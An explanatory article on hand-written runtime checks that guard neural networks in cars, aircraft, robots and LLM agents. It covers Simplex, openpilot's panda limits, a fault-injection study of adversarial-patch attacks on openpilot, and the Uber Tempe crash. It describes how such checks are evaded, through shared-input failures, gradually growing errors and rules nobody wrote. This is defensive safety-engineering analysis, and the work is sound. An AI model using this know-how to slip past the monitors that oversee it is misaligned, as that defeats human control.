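# Rule-based plausibility checks around learned components in cars, robots, medical devices and LLM agents

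## What a rule-based check on a learned component is

A neural network is a program that gets its behaviour from training on data, and its designers usually cannot predict how it will respond to every input. When a network steers a car, moves a robot arm, sets an insulin dose or books a flight, engineers often put a short piece of hand-written code between it and the outside world. This code compares each output with a fixed rule and keeps any output that breaks the rule from taking effect.

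Steering makes a simple example. Suppose a network takes in camera images and, fifty times a second, proposes a steering command between −100 (full left) and 100 (full right). The hand-written code holds two limits. With $u_t$ for the proposed command and $u_{t-1}$ for the command that last went to the steering motor, it requires

$$|u_t| \le 50 \quad \text{and} \quad |u_t - u_{t-1}| \le 5.$$

If the last command was 20, a proposal of 80 breaks both limits, a proposal of 40 breaks only the limit on change, and a proposal of 23 goes through. These numbers are illustrative. With them, the steering needs at least ten commands, or a fifth of a second, to go from straight ahead to its limit, regardless of what generates the proposals.

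The network here is the *learned component*, meaning any part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data. The two-limit test is a *check*, which is hand-written code that tests a learned component's output against an explicit rule before the output takes effect. The *fallback* is whatever the system does when a check rejects an output, such as braking, stopping a dose or returning an error. This arrangement has many names, including run time assurance in aerospace. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a monitor plus a backup controller that replaces or modifies a command when safety requires it. In that paper, the command can also come from a human pilot, because nothing in the monitor depends on how the command was produced.

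### Four places for a check

An engineer can put a check on the network's inputs. A speed reading of 900 km/h from a family car, for example, must be wrong. Hobbs and colleagues call such tests "reasonableness checks" and pair them with monitoring for missing "heartbeat" signals, the regular pulses that show a component is still running. For camera images, conventional image processing can detect sensor defects, bad light or water droplets on the lens. In their survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) find that these methods miss subtler problems, such as an object of a kind absent from the training data. The network can also give a wrong answer when the image is good.

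A check can also test the network's description of the world. An object detector turns an image into a list of cars, cyclists and pedestrians with positions and sizes. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, list the ways this output can be wrong: the detector misses an object, invents one, puts it in the wrong class or gets its size wrong. The correct list isn't available while the car is driving, so a check can only test the detector's list indirectly, by comparing it with another sensor, with known physics or with the list from a moment earlier. One rule that Ferreira and colleagues cite flags objects that appear and disappear in successive video frames, because real pedestrians do not flicker in this way.

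The steering limits apply at a third place, the command. They use no information about the scene, so they take little compute and are hard to fool, but this also makes them weak. A steady command of 30 satisfies both limits even when it steers the car into oncoming traffic.

Steps that are harmless one at a time can add up to harm, as ten small refunds on the same ticket would. To catch this, a check has to cover a whole plan or transaction. In a car, this might be the path for the next few seconds, which code can test for collisions and for leaving the road. For an agent built on a large language model (LLM), it might be a complete refund, which code compares with the fare rules before the booking tool runs.

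Often, a rule-based check can go in only one place. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of an emergency braking system that should stop for pedestrians but only slow down slightly for moving vehicles. Raw laser distances don't distinguish the two, so a rule based on them would have to stop the car for everything. A rule on raw camera pixels is not feasible because no one can write "pedestrian" as a formula over pixel values. The rule therefore has to test the learned detector's output.

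### What happens when a rule fires

The simplest response to a failed check is to reject the output and do nothing more, which works only where inaction is safe. The company comma.ai relies on this condition for openpilot, its open-source driver assistance software. Its post *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* states that doing nothing is always a safe option in a "level 2" system, where a human driver must supervise the whole time. The argument depends heavily on that driver, because a car with nobody at the wheel would leave the road if it stopped steering in a bend.

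Clipping replaces the output with the nearest permitted value, so in the steering example a proposal of 40 after a command of 20 becomes 25. Hobbs and colleagues describe a more elaborate method called active set invariance filtering. At every step, the software solves a small optimisation problem to find the command closest to the proposed one that still keeps the system safe. This method intervenes smoothly but needs more computation. Both methods require an output that has a nearest permitted value, such as a steering torque, so neither can correct a passenger's name on a ticket.

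A system can instead hand control to a simpler controller. The switch is abrupt, and near the rule's boundary control can flip back and forth many times a second, which wears out motors and unsettles passengers. Designers therefore often latch the switch, so that the simple controller keeps control until a separate release condition is met. The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) works this way. When it computes that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, it rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g and holds the manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the terrain. In May 2016 it recovered the jet of an unconscious student pilot less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

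The remaining response is to ask a person. This works for a refund that can wait an hour, but much less well for a car at speed, because a driver taking over needs time to understand the situation.

Every check makes two kinds of error. A *missed failure* is a harmful output that passes, and a *false block* is an acceptable output that the check rejects. Tightening a limit usually reduces missed failures but increases false blocks. For example, steering limits that stop a faulty jerk of the wheel also stop a correct swerve around a child. Which error matters more depends on the consequences of the fallback. Hobbs and colleagues contrast Auto GCAS with a lift door. A door that reopens for no reason is a small annoyance, since people can take the stairs, while a door that closes on someone is serious. False blocks matter much more in the cockpit. One pilot told researchers that a single needless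 pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. In a 1995 study, pilots flew at the ground from many angles and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The results led to a design criterion: an automatic recovery is not a nuisance if it starts within 1.5 seconds of the last moment at which the aircraft could still avoid the ground.

A low error rate can also produce frequent errors when a check runs often. A check that runs fifty times a second runs 180,000 times an hour, so one false block in 100,000 tests means almost two an hour.

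### What a rule guarantees, and what it leaves out

A hand-written rule is attractive because someone can prove things about it without understanding the learned component. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, shows this with sorting. The example combines a fast sorting program that nobody has managed to verify with bubble sort, which is slow but proven correct. The fast program runs under a timer, and one pass through its output checks that each item is in order. If the output fails the check or comes late, the system uses bubble sort instead. The combined system always sorts correctly, whatever the fast program does, and Sha adds that the proof would still hold if a human did the fast sorting.

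Verified code also restricts the fast program to rearranging the items, so that it cannot change, add or delete any. Without that restriction, the program could return an empty list, which would pass the test for order because an empty list counts as sorted. A rule guarantees only the condition it states, so it does not protect against a harm that its author did not think of or could not express. Cheng and colleagues concede that formal specifications for systems of this kind are usually incomplete.

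Even a harm that someone did think of can slip past a rule about the present moment. "The car must not touch the wall" is a clear rule, and in an example from Hobbs and colleagues a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour obeys it. That car will crash all the same. The useful rule covers the states from which the car can still stop. With distance $d$, speed $v$ and maximum braking $a$, the condition is

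$$v^2 \le 2ad.$$

A car braking at 8 m/s², which is hard but realistic, needs about 125 metres to stop from 100 miles per hour. Two feet from the wall, its highest safe speed is about 7 miles per hour. The formula is reliable only if the car can brake at the assumed value of $a$, so a proof that assumes 8 m/s² doesn't apply on ice.

The requirements for Auto GCAS illustrate how much has to be specified for a real system. The central rule is that the system should recover the aircraft when its projected path meets the terrain. A longer list of prohibitions says when the system must not activate, which includes during aerial refuelling, during landing, at too low a speed and at too high an angle of attack. Each prohibition prevents a harm that the central rule alone would have allowed or even caused. The requirements also rank "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above "prevent collisions".

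Even a correct rule can miss some failures. In a *shared-input failure*, the same wrong data defeat both the learned component and the check. Suppose a sensor reports 60 metres to the car ahead when the true distance is 20. The network proposes to accelerate, the check calculates from the same 60 metres that there is room to stop, and the command passes. Ferreira and colleagues observe that traditional safety monitors often take the system's estimate of its surroundings for granted, which was more reasonable before neural networks produced the estimate. Wrong data can also make a check intervene dangerously. With a faulty navigation unit, Auto GCAS could in principle roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground, so the requirements forbid it to act when a supporting subsystem has failed. The obvious remedy is a separate sensor. Laser range measurements can show that a camera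 network has put a surface in the wrong place, but they are of little use for purely semantic questions, such as which class an object belongs to.

### Learned monitors

When nobody can write the rule, it can be learned from data too. A learned monitor is a statistical model or second network that estimates whether the main network's output can be trusted. The most common kind detects unfamiliar inputs. The main network's own confidence is a poor guide to whether an input is unfamiliar. Cheng and colleagues trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and then showed them 10,000 pictures of clothing. The digit classifier assigned a probability between 0.95 and 1 to some digit for around 4,000 of the pictures.

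Detectors of unfamiliar inputs therefore use other signs. Some use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, and raise an alarm when the rebuilt image differs too much from the original. A network trained only on road scenes is expected to rebuild other images badly. Other detectors record which neurons in a chosen layer are active for each training example and store these patterns. At run time, they raise an alarm if the new pattern is too far from every stored one. Both methods end in a threshold that looks like a rule, but the quantity compared with it depends on the training data, and no one can tell from the threshold which situations will pass.

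Learned monitors can catch problems that hand-written rules cannot, but the evidence for how well they do so is mixed. Ferreira and colleagues report that several methods gave unsatisfactory results in a comparative study after doing well in their original papers. They also object to making unfamiliar inputs the target, since an unfamiliar input need not be dangerous and networks make many mistakes on familiar ones. In a more recent survey, *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception*, Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2025) conclude that no single monitor of this type covers all the risks. A learned monitor also has the same lack of guarantees that made a monitor necessary. This is a good reason to distinguish it from a hand-written rule, because an engineer can trace a hand-written rule's miss to a specific line and argue about it.

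### The Simplex architecture

Engineers used simple, trusted components to check complex ones before the complex ones were neural networks. The best-known form of this pattern is the Simplex architecture, described in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995), from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. The paper addresses the problem of upgrading software in factories and armed forces, which kept outdated versions because a bug in a new one could stop a production line or worse. The usual protection was to run copies on several computers and take a majority vote, but this doesn't work for upgrades. An improvement has no effect until the new version runs on a majority of the computers, and by then a bug in that version can also win the vote.

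Simplex lets the new controller run while a trusted one stands by, with a monitor between them. The monitor checks whether the trusted controller could still recover the system after a given command. This is much easier to determine at run time than whether the command is the right one, which is often impossible to tell. Sha's rule is to reject any command that might lead to instability and to give every other command "the benefit of doubt". He finds the same idea in the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight controller should keep the aircraft within the range that a second controller, derived from the 747's established control laws, can handle.

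Hobbs and colleagues ask who checks the checker. The Simplex approach is to keep the trusted part small enough for people to verify. According to Sha, they must show that faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the simple part, that the simple part always runs in time, and that it works under every fault they have agreed to consider. The extra parts still add cost and new ways to fail, and Hobbs and colleagues advise using a simple controller alone if it can do the whole job.

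In the traditional design, the simple, trusted controller keeps control permanently once it has taken over. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) adapts the scheme to neural controllers by adding a way to hand control back and by retraining the network after it proposes something unsafe. *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2026) describes a version built around a network that balances an upright pendulum on a rotating arm. The monitor uses the angles and speeds to compute a single number that is 0 at perfect balance and below 1 wherever the simple controller can certainly recover. The simple controller takes over when the number reaches 1 and returns control to the network only when it falls below 0.1, which prevents rapid switching between the two. The computation takes less than half a microsecond, while the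 full path through the network and back can take almost four milliseconds. The network runs under Linux in an isolated part of the chip and has no direct access to the motor or the sensors.

Even here, the guarantee is slightly incomplete, because a bad command could in theory move the pendulum from a safe state to an unrecoverable one in a single step. The monitor should therefore test the predicted next state. Nesti and colleagues left out this prediction because timing was tight, their estimate of the recoverable region was cautious, and the problem never came up in extensive experiments.

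A pendulum has known equations and two angles to measure. The check on the second system, a rover that drives down a corridor with a camera and a laser scanner, fell back on limits such as maximum speed and distance to obstacles. On the road, the harder problem is designing the trusted controller. Ferreira and colleagues point out that a simple controller for a car is difficult to design without a neural network to find the road and the people on it. The usual fallbacks are then a human driver, who may react too slowly, and emergency braking, which can be dangerous on a motorway.

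## openpilot's limits on steering and acceleration

openpilot uses the human driver as its fallback, and most of its checks exist so that this driver can take over in time. The software combines adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and keeps a distance from the car ahead, with automatic lane centring. It runs on a small computer behind the windscreen and works through the electronic steering, throttle and brakes that manufacturers already fit for their own assistance features.

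### From the camera to the car

Twenty times a second, a neural network takes in images from road-facing cameras and predicts where the car should go. The company, comma for short, trained the network on recordings of people driving. Conventional code turns the prediction into steering and acceleration commands and puts them in the particular car's message format. The commands go to a CAN bus, the shared wiring over which a car's computers exchange short messages. According to *opendbc*, comma's open-source code for communicating with cars, a cable harness splits one of the car's CAN buses so that openpilot can send its own commands there.

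Every command must pass through the panda, a separate microcontroller that runs the safety code. According to *Welcome to panda*, the introduction to its firmware, each panda has safety logic specific to the vehicle. The panda starts in a silent mode and sends nothing until openpilot selects the safety mode for the car. It then checks each outgoing message and drops any that break a rule, rather than clipping the command to a permitted value. It has no backup controller.

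### When openpilot may control the car

The most important rule depends on a yes-or-no variable called "controls_allowed". While its value is "no", only neutral commands can pass, such as a request for zero steering. According to *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, turning on cruise control sets the value to "yes", and cancelling cruise control or pressing the brake immediately sets it back to "no". Pressing the accelerator also sets it to "no" by default, but comma provides an option to keep openpilot engaged while the driver accelerates, since General Motors and Tesla allow this in their own systems.

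A rule like this only works if the software can't switch itself on, so the panda checks for evidence that a person pressed a button. comma's tests for Hyundai cars, in *Source code for panda.tests.safety.hyundai_common*, cover cars whose own computer controls the speed. Cruise control must switch on, and the driver must have pressed a suitable button within the last eight readings. openpilot can imitate the "cancel" button while cruise control is on and the "resume" button while it already has permission to steer, but it can never imitate the "set" button.

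The panda reads button, pedal and speed data from the car's own messages, which can be wrong. On Ford models the steering limits vary with speed, so the safety code compares speed readings from two of the car's computers and withdraws openpilot's permission to control the car if they differ by more than 2 m/s. This gives modest protection against a shared-input failure, but only if the two readings aren't wrong in the same way.

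### Bounds on acceleration and torque

Once openpilot has permission, numerical limits restrict what it can request. On most Toyotas, including the Camry, it steers by requesting torque from the power-steering motor a hundred times a second. comma's published code for these cars contains the following values, with torque in the car's own units.

| Quantity | Limit | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | 2.0 m/s² | openpilot requests at most 1.5 m/s², for smoother driving |
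| Braking | 3.5 m/s² | less than half of hard braking |
| Steering torque | 1,500 units either way | sharp bends can need more |
| Increase in torque | 15 units per command | one second from zero to the maximum |
| Decrease in torque | 25 units per command | 0.6 seconds from the maximum to zero |
| Gap between requested and measured motor torque | 350 units | the request cannot run far ahead of the motor |

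openpilot's controller applies these limits when it computes a command, and the panda then tests the result against its own. The panda's version can be slightly looser. On Fords, for example, comma allows the panda a higher rate of change than the controller uses, to avoid false blocks. In normal driving the panda should therefore have little to reject. It matters when the controller has a bug, or when a user has replaced the controller with something else.

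The braking limit lengthens stopping distances. From 30 m/s (67 mph), a car braking at 3.5 m/s² takes about 129 metres to stop, compared with 56 metres at 8 m/s². In its list of *Limitations*, comma warns that openpilot may not stop in time when a vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. Harder braking has to come from the driver or from the manufacturer's emergency braking system, and on Fords the panda drops any message that would disable that system.

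A separate requirement covers the driver's own hands on the wheel. In 2018 comma set the standard that a driver must be able to correct openpilot's steering with less than 3 newton metres of extra torque, which takes little effort. On most Hyundai and Kia models, the controller gives way as the driver pushes back. The maximum torque is 384 units. When the driver pushes against the system with a torque of $x$ units, and $x$ is more than 50, the maximum falls to

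$$384 - 2(x - 50),$$

which reaches zero at $x = 242$. Beyond that point openpilot cannot oppose the driver at all.

These rules depend on openpilot using the steering commands that the manufacturer designed for driver assistance, which have their own limits. A power-steering motor can overpower a person. Many cars also have a parking mode that permits high torque at low speed, and someone could get that torque on a motorway by sending the steering system a false speed. When comma tried this with a Prius on a closed airstrip, the person who wrote about the test thought the car would flip. The company advises against ever doing this on a public road and doubts that any outside safety code could make the method safe.

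### What the lateral limit means

A torque limit doesn't tell a driver how far the car will move. *Safety*, comma's current statement of its safety design, gives a more useful figure: at maximum actuation, the car needs 0.9 seconds to move one metre sideways. If the lateral acceleration $a$ is constant, the sideways distance after time $t$ is $d = \tfrac{1}{2}at^2$, so

$$a = \frac{2d}{t^2} = \frac{2 \times 1}{0.9^2} \approx 2.5 \text{ m/s}^2,$$

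or about a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity.

comma derives its figure from two international standards, ISO 11270 and ISO 15622. The first of these, ISO's *Intelligent transport systems*, covers lane keeping and gives example limits of 3 m/s² for lateral acceleration and 5 m/s³ for jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. At a constant 3 m/s² the car would move a metre in 0.82 seconds. With the jerk limit as well, the acceleration needs 0.6 seconds to build up, and the metre takes about 1.1 seconds. comma's 0.9 seconds falls between the two, so 2.5 m/s² is best read as an average over the manoeuvre.

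On a car that accepts torque commands, the panda limits torque, not acceleration. The relation between the two varies with the car and its speed, so engineers have to find it by experiment. comma added its limits after "injection testing", in which engineers send bad commands to a real car and see how it responds.

Other cars accept a steering angle or a curvature instead, and a fixed cap works badly for these. comma's test code for Fords has a maximum curvature of 0.02 per metre, a turn with a radius of 50 metres. That is reasonable in a car park, but at 25 m/s it would need a lateral acceleration of $v^2 \times 0.02 = 12.5$ m/s², more than ordinary tyres can provide. At that speed the protection comes from two other limits, on how fast the curvature can change and how far it can depart from the measured curvature. In June 2025 comma introduced a more direct rule with its support for Tesla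 cars. *openpilot 0.9.9*, the release announcement, describes limits on lateral acceleration and jerk that stay the same at all speeds. The acceleration limit makes the permitted curvature shrink with the square of the speed. In the same announcement, comma promised this change for Fords, Nissans and newer Toyota RAV4s.

### Why comma says the network doesn't matter for safety

comma's argument starts from the supervising driver, who corrects the car when it goes the wrong way. The system must then guarantee that the driver can take over immediately and that the car never changes course too fast for the driver to react. The panda enforces both guarantees without using anything that the network produces. comma concludes that "none of openpilot's functional safety depends on the neural network" and invites users to experiment with the models, the controls and even the sensors, provided they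 leave the panda code and the driver monitoring alone.

In engineering, "functional safety" covers only harm from malfunctioning electronics. If a network works as built but picks a bad path, that falls outside functional safety, and comma's engineers class it as a quality problem. They also argued in 2018 that no driver assistance system on the market came with safety guarantees for its perception or planning. This is a fair defence against the charge that openpilot is unusually lax, but it doesn't show that systems without such guarantees are safe.

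The premise that "doing nothing is always a safe option" is harder to accept. Suppose openpilot is holding a car in a bend at 30 m/s and the steering torque suddenly vanishes. At the limit of 2.5 m/s², the tightest bend it could have been holding has a radius of 360 metres. If the car goes straight on, it will be a metre off its path after 0.9 seconds, so doing nothing is safe for about a second, and after that only if the driver has acted. The steering limit also limits the harm from losing steering torque, because it means openpilot can only have been holding the car in a gentle bend. comma's 2018 requirements included at least one second of reaction time after a loss of steering in a turn.

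### A command that passes every check

The premise about the driver matters even more when openpilot keeps steering. For example, a car 1.8 metres wide might be in the middle of a straight lane 3.6 metres wide, with 0.9 metres of room on each side. The network mistakes a line of tar for a lane marking, one of the errors that comma warns about, and steers towards it with a lateral acceleration of 0.5 m/s². The driver has turned on cruise control and touched neither pedal, so the panda permits steering. The torque is well below the maximum and rises slowly, so every message passes the panda's checks.

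The car reaches the edge of its lane after 1.9 seconds and is entirely in the next lane after 3.3. A driver who is watching, with hands near the wheel, has time to correct this, but one who reads a text message for four seconds does not. At the full 2.5 m/s², the times would be about 0.85 and 1.5 seconds, so the limits give the driver more time than a violent jerk of the wheel would. But no rule about torque can detect the departure, because the panda receives no information about where the lane is.

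Driver monitoring has to handle this case, using a camera that faces the driver and a second neural network that looks for signs of distraction. When it finds them, openpilot gives escalating warnings. This weakens comma's claim of independence, because although the panda's guarantees hold whatever either network does, they protect people only if the driver is attentive, and openpilot checks that with a learned component. *Limitations* says the monitoring cannot always tell when a driver is tired or inattentive, for example in the dark or when the face is partly hidden. The monitoring also starts a countdown before it sounds an alert, so a short glance away may produce no warning even if the car drifts in that time.

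In 2026 comma released a driver-monitoring model that was better at detecting phones, and compared 71 devices before and after the change. Phone use with openpilot engaged fell significantly. This is encouraging, but comma measured phone use with the same model that issues the warnings, so neither figure includes use that the model missed. The comparison also doesn't measure how quickly a driver who has looked away regains control.

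### How comma tests the safety code

The panda's code is small enough to test thoroughly, and comma does so. Each supported car variant has unit tests, which call a piece of code with chosen inputs and compare the result with the expected one. The Ford tests try acceleration requests in steps of 0.05 m/s² from well below the permitted range to well above it, with "controls_allowed" on and off. They also try 8,000 pairs of speed readings to confirm that the panda withdraws permission when the two readings differ by too much.

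Other tests examine the code without running it. An automatic checker looks for violations of MISRA C:2012, a set of car-industry coding rules that restricts error-prone uses of the C language. *opendbc* also lists a mutation test for the MISRA checks. Mutation testing means deliberately adding errors to see whether a test detects them. Here it shows whether the checker would catch a breach of the coding rules, but not whether the unit tests would catch a wrong steering limit. For the unit tests, comma requires 100% line coverage, meaning that they must run every line of the safety code at least once.

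Before each release, comma also tests openpilot in simulation, on the actual hardware and in vehicles. openpilot is open source, so others can publish modified versions, called forks. A fork that changes the safety code can't use the openpilot name. It must also keep the full test suite, pass every test and add tests for its changes. comma bans forks that break its safety rules, and their users, from its servers.

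Full line coverage is a good standard for code of this kind, but tests can achieve it and still miss a wrong limit. Suppose a programmer types 15,000 instead of 1,500 as the Camry's maximum torque. One test with a request of zero and another with a request of 20,000 would run every line of the rule and pass, while the panda accepted ten times the intended torque. Finer tests, like the ones for Ford, would reveal this mistake, but not a limit that matches its specification and is too high for the car on a wet road, because they only compare the code with the specification.

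Missing rules are a bigger problem, and line coverage can't detect them because it measures only code that someone has written. The panda could reach 100% with no rule about lanes, and deleting a rule together with its tests would leave the figure at 100%. To find missing rules, engineers have to start from what the car might do and whom it might hurt. The US road safety regulator NHTSA sponsored such an analysis of a generic lane-centring system, following the concept phase of ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. That phase comes before any code exists. comma's own hazard analysis produced its two main requirements, that the driver can take over immediately and that the car doesn't change course suddenly.

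Most of the remaining hazards are ones that comma leaves to the driver. *Limitations* warns that openpilot may not steer around stopped vehicles, construction barriers, pedestrians or children. The acceleration limits leave a similar gap. They allow a request to speed up at 1.5 m/s² on an empty road, but also 20 metres behind a stationary lorry that the network has failed to detect. Researchers have studied this kind of failure in openpilot by fault injection, the deliberate corruption of its signals.

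## Emergency braking as a check on a learned distance estimate

The panda's acceleration limits don't stop openpilot from speeding up towards a vehicle directly in front when its neural network badly overestimates the distance. Automatic emergency braking can catch this mistake by calculating how soon the car will hit the vehicle ahead and overriding the cruise control when that time gets too short. How well it works depends mostly on where it gets its own distance reading.

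### Time to collision

*Time to collision* is the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the closing speed. With $d$ for the distance, $v$ for the car's own speed and $v_{\text{lead}}$ for the speed of the vehicle ahead,

$$\text{TTC} = \frac{d}{v - v_{\text{lead}}}.$$

Time to collision is the time until contact if neither vehicle changes speed. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) built a braking rule on this quantity and tested it with openpilot in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*. The rule brakes in three stages, with thresholds that rise with the car's own speed.

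| Time to collision falls below | Braking | Threshold at 50 mph |
|---|---|---|
| $v/3.8$ | 90% | 5.9 s |
| $v/5.8$ | 95% | 3.9 s |
| $v/9.8$ | 100% | 2.3 s |

Speed divided by deceleration gives the time a car needs to stop, so these are the stopping times at 3.8, 5.8 and 9.8 m/s². The last figure is the acceleration due to gravity, which is about the highest deceleration ordinary tyres allow on a dry road. A separate warning to brake sounds when the time to collision drops below the time the driver would need to stop plus 2.5 seconds to react.

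Suppose a car is doing 50 mph (22.4 m/s) behind a car doing 30 mph (13.4 m/s), so the gap closes at 8.9 m/s. At a true distance of 20 metres, the time to collision is 2.2 seconds, below the last threshold, so the rule applies full braking. If the network overestimates the distance by 38 metres, the rule divides 58 metres by the same closing speed, gets 6.5 seconds and leaves the brakes off. In this shared-input failure, the code has no bug and calculates correctly from the wrong distance.

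Even with perfect data, the rule misses some dangers. A car following two metres behind another at the same speed has a closing speed of zero, so its time to collision is infinite. The rule also does nothing about a car that leaves the road with no vehicle ahead.

In other situations it is very cautious. In the example, a steady deceleration of $8.9^2/(2 \times 20)$, or about 2 m/s², would avoid the collision from 20 metres. The first stage of braking would have started 53 metres behind the slower car, where less than 0.8 m/s² would be enough. A driver who was about to change lanes and overtake would get 90% braking instead. Chen and colleagues tested the rule only in runs with faults, so their results cover its missed failures but provide little evidence about its false blocks.

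### How the study injected faults

The faults simulate a known kind of attack, in which a specially designed pattern on the back of a vehicle or on the road surface makes a neural network misjudge distance or the course of the lane. Chen and colleagues changed the network's outputs directly, by amounts that earlier attack research had achieved, rather than using real patterns, many of which fail to fool the network.

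The error in the distance estimate grew as the car approached the vehicle ahead. The software added 10 metres to the estimate when that vehicle was within 80 metres, 15 metres when it was within 25, and 38 metres when it was within 20. The steering fault changed the network's desired curvature by 3% when the car drove over a marked patch of road. A third type of fault combined the distance and steering faults.

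The study ran openpilot 0.9.7 in the MetaDrive driving simulator. The car drove at 50 mph toward slower traffic in six scenarios, including one where the vehicle ahead braked to a stop and another where a vehicle cut in from the next lane. Each scenario was run ten times for every combination of two starting distances and three fault types, giving 360 runs, or 120 per fault type.

Chen and colleagues then tested safeguards in various combinations. They copied the panda's acceleration limits into the simulation and added a simulated driver with a reaction time of 2.5 seconds. The driver brakes after a collision warning or an unexpected acceleration, and steers back to the centre when the car gets within half a metre of a lane line. The emergency braking used either the corrupted distance or a clean one from an independent source. When safeguards conflicted, the emergency braking had the highest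 priority and the acceleration limits the lowest.

openpilot crashed in 12 of 120 runs without any fault, and ten of those crashes happened when the vehicle ahead braked to a stop. With faults and no safeguards, every run ended in an accident. The next table gives the share of these accidents that each combination prevented.

| Safeguards | False distance | False steering | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
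| Braking, corrupted distance | 19.17% | 40.00% | 25.83% |
| Braking, independent distance | 100% | 40.83% | 41.67% |
| Driver | 40.00% | 48.33% | 69.17% |
| Driver and limits | 45.00% | 45.83% | 38.33% |
| Driver, limits and braking, corrupted distance | 50.83% | 47.27% | 50.00% |
| Driver, limits and braking, independent distance | 100% | 53.33% | 51.67% |
| Learned model, clean inputs | 32.50% | 40.00% | 23.08% |

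### The value of a second sensor

When the distance estimate was false, the same braking rule prevented every accident if it used an independent reading, but only 19.17% of accidents if it used the corrupted one. With the corrupted reading, braking also activated in 19.17% of runs, so it seems to have prevented an accident whenever it activated.

The 100% is best read as an upper limit because the independent source in the simulation was always right, while a real radar can miss a stationary car or mistake a metal sign for one. Some cars don't have a separate sensor for emergency braking, and Chen and colleagues note that others may switch emergency braking off while driver assistance is on.

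A rule comparing successive distance estimates could also catch the injected error, without a second sensor. The error jumps from 15 to 38 metres as the true distance falls below 20, so the estimate leaps from about 35 metres to 58 in an instant, faster than any vehicle can move. The study didn't include such a rule, and an attacker could avoid it by increasing the error gradually.

The learned model in the last row is a small neural network that Chen and colleagues trained on fault-free driving to predict the right throttle and steering. It took over when the accumulated difference between its predictions and openpilot's commands grew too large. Like the independent braking, it had clean inputs. In the false-distance runs it cut collisions with the vehicle ahead to 1.67%, but the car left its lane or hit a vehicle beside it in 65.83%. A better-trained model might avoid this, but with clean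 data, a rule that only divides distance by speed did much better than the network.

Emergency braking helped much less with steering faults, as one would expect of a rule that doesn't take the lane into account. Surprisingly, it still prevented 40.83% of these accidents. Chen and colleagues explain that openpilot was accelerating hard towards the vehicle ahead, which triggered the brakes and stopped the car before it left its lane. The rule would therefore have prevented none of these accidents on an empty road.

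The driver's alertness mattered more for these faults. A driver who reacted in one second prevented 77.5% of the steering accidents, while one who took 3.5 seconds prevented 40%. With the driver, the limits and corrupted braking all active, cutting road friction by three-quarters reduced the share of accidents prevented from 47.27% to 18.33%.

### When safeguards get in each other's way

Adding the actuator limits to the driver made little difference when there was only one fault. The number of accidents prevented rose from 48 to 54 out of 120 for false distances and fell from 58 to 55 for false steering, differences small enough to be chance. With both faults at once, it fell from 83 to 46, a drop too large to dismiss as chance.

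For combined faults, the driver alone prevented 69.17% of accidents, while the driver with limits and emergency braking prevented only 50% to 51.67%. Chen and colleagues attribute the poorer result to emergency braking having priority and overriding a driver who would have done better by steering. This explanation is plausible, as the driver steered in only 12.5% of runs with independent braking, down from 32.5% with the limits alone.

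But the study's results point to another cause. The figure was already down to 38.33% with the limits and no emergency braking, and adding the braking raised it. The drop came either from the limits or from something else about that set of runs. One guess is that the simulated limits blocked some of openpilot's own hard braking along with its errors. Testing this would require a run with the limits alone, or one with the driver and the braking but no limits, and the study has neither.

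The data also have some errors. For the driver alone with false distances, the shares of the three possible outcomes add up to 92%. A misprint would explain this, since changing the share of forward collisions from 51.17% to 59.17% makes the row add up to 100% and gives a whole number of runs. Other rows can't come from 120 runs; the 47.27% in the table, for example, fits 52 out of 110. These errors don't affect the contrast between 100% and 19.17%, but they are a reason not to rely much on differences of a few points. The 69.17% is probably not a misprint, because the driver prevented a similar share of accidents from combined faults, between 53% and 71%, when Chen and colleagues varied the reaction time.

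### Why Uber had turned emergency braking off

When two safeguards conflict, engineers may be tempted to remove one. Uber removed one from its self-driving test cars. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of these cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 with Uber's own sensors and driving software, and an operator sat behind the wheel.

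The Volvo came with an emergency braking system that could detect pedestrians, but it was inactive whenever Uber's software was driving. According to Fortune (2018), Uber told investigators that it disabled the system to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior". The final report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives two more specific reasons. Uber's radars used the same frequencies as Volvo's, so each system was likely to misread the other's signals. The Volvo's brake module also had no way to prioritize one command over the other if both systems sent braking commands.

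When Uber's own software detected an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard again and the operator had a chance to take over. Uber added this delay to prevent violent manoeuvres in response to hazards that did not exist. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began.

The software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It switched several times between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and after each switch it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. It detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, and then the one-second delay began. With 0.2 seconds left, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. The car hit her at 39 mph. The operator had been looking down for about five of the last six seconds.

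Removing the delay alone would have helped little, because Uber also limited emergency braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³. If braking within those limits couldn't prevent a collision, the software didn't use emergency braking to reduce the impact speed. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was travelling at 43 mph, about 22 metres from the pedestrian. A rough calculation gives an impact speed of about 18 mph if the car had immediately braked at 7 m/s², but about 35 mph with the limit on the rate of increase, because braking would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach full strength, longer than the time left.

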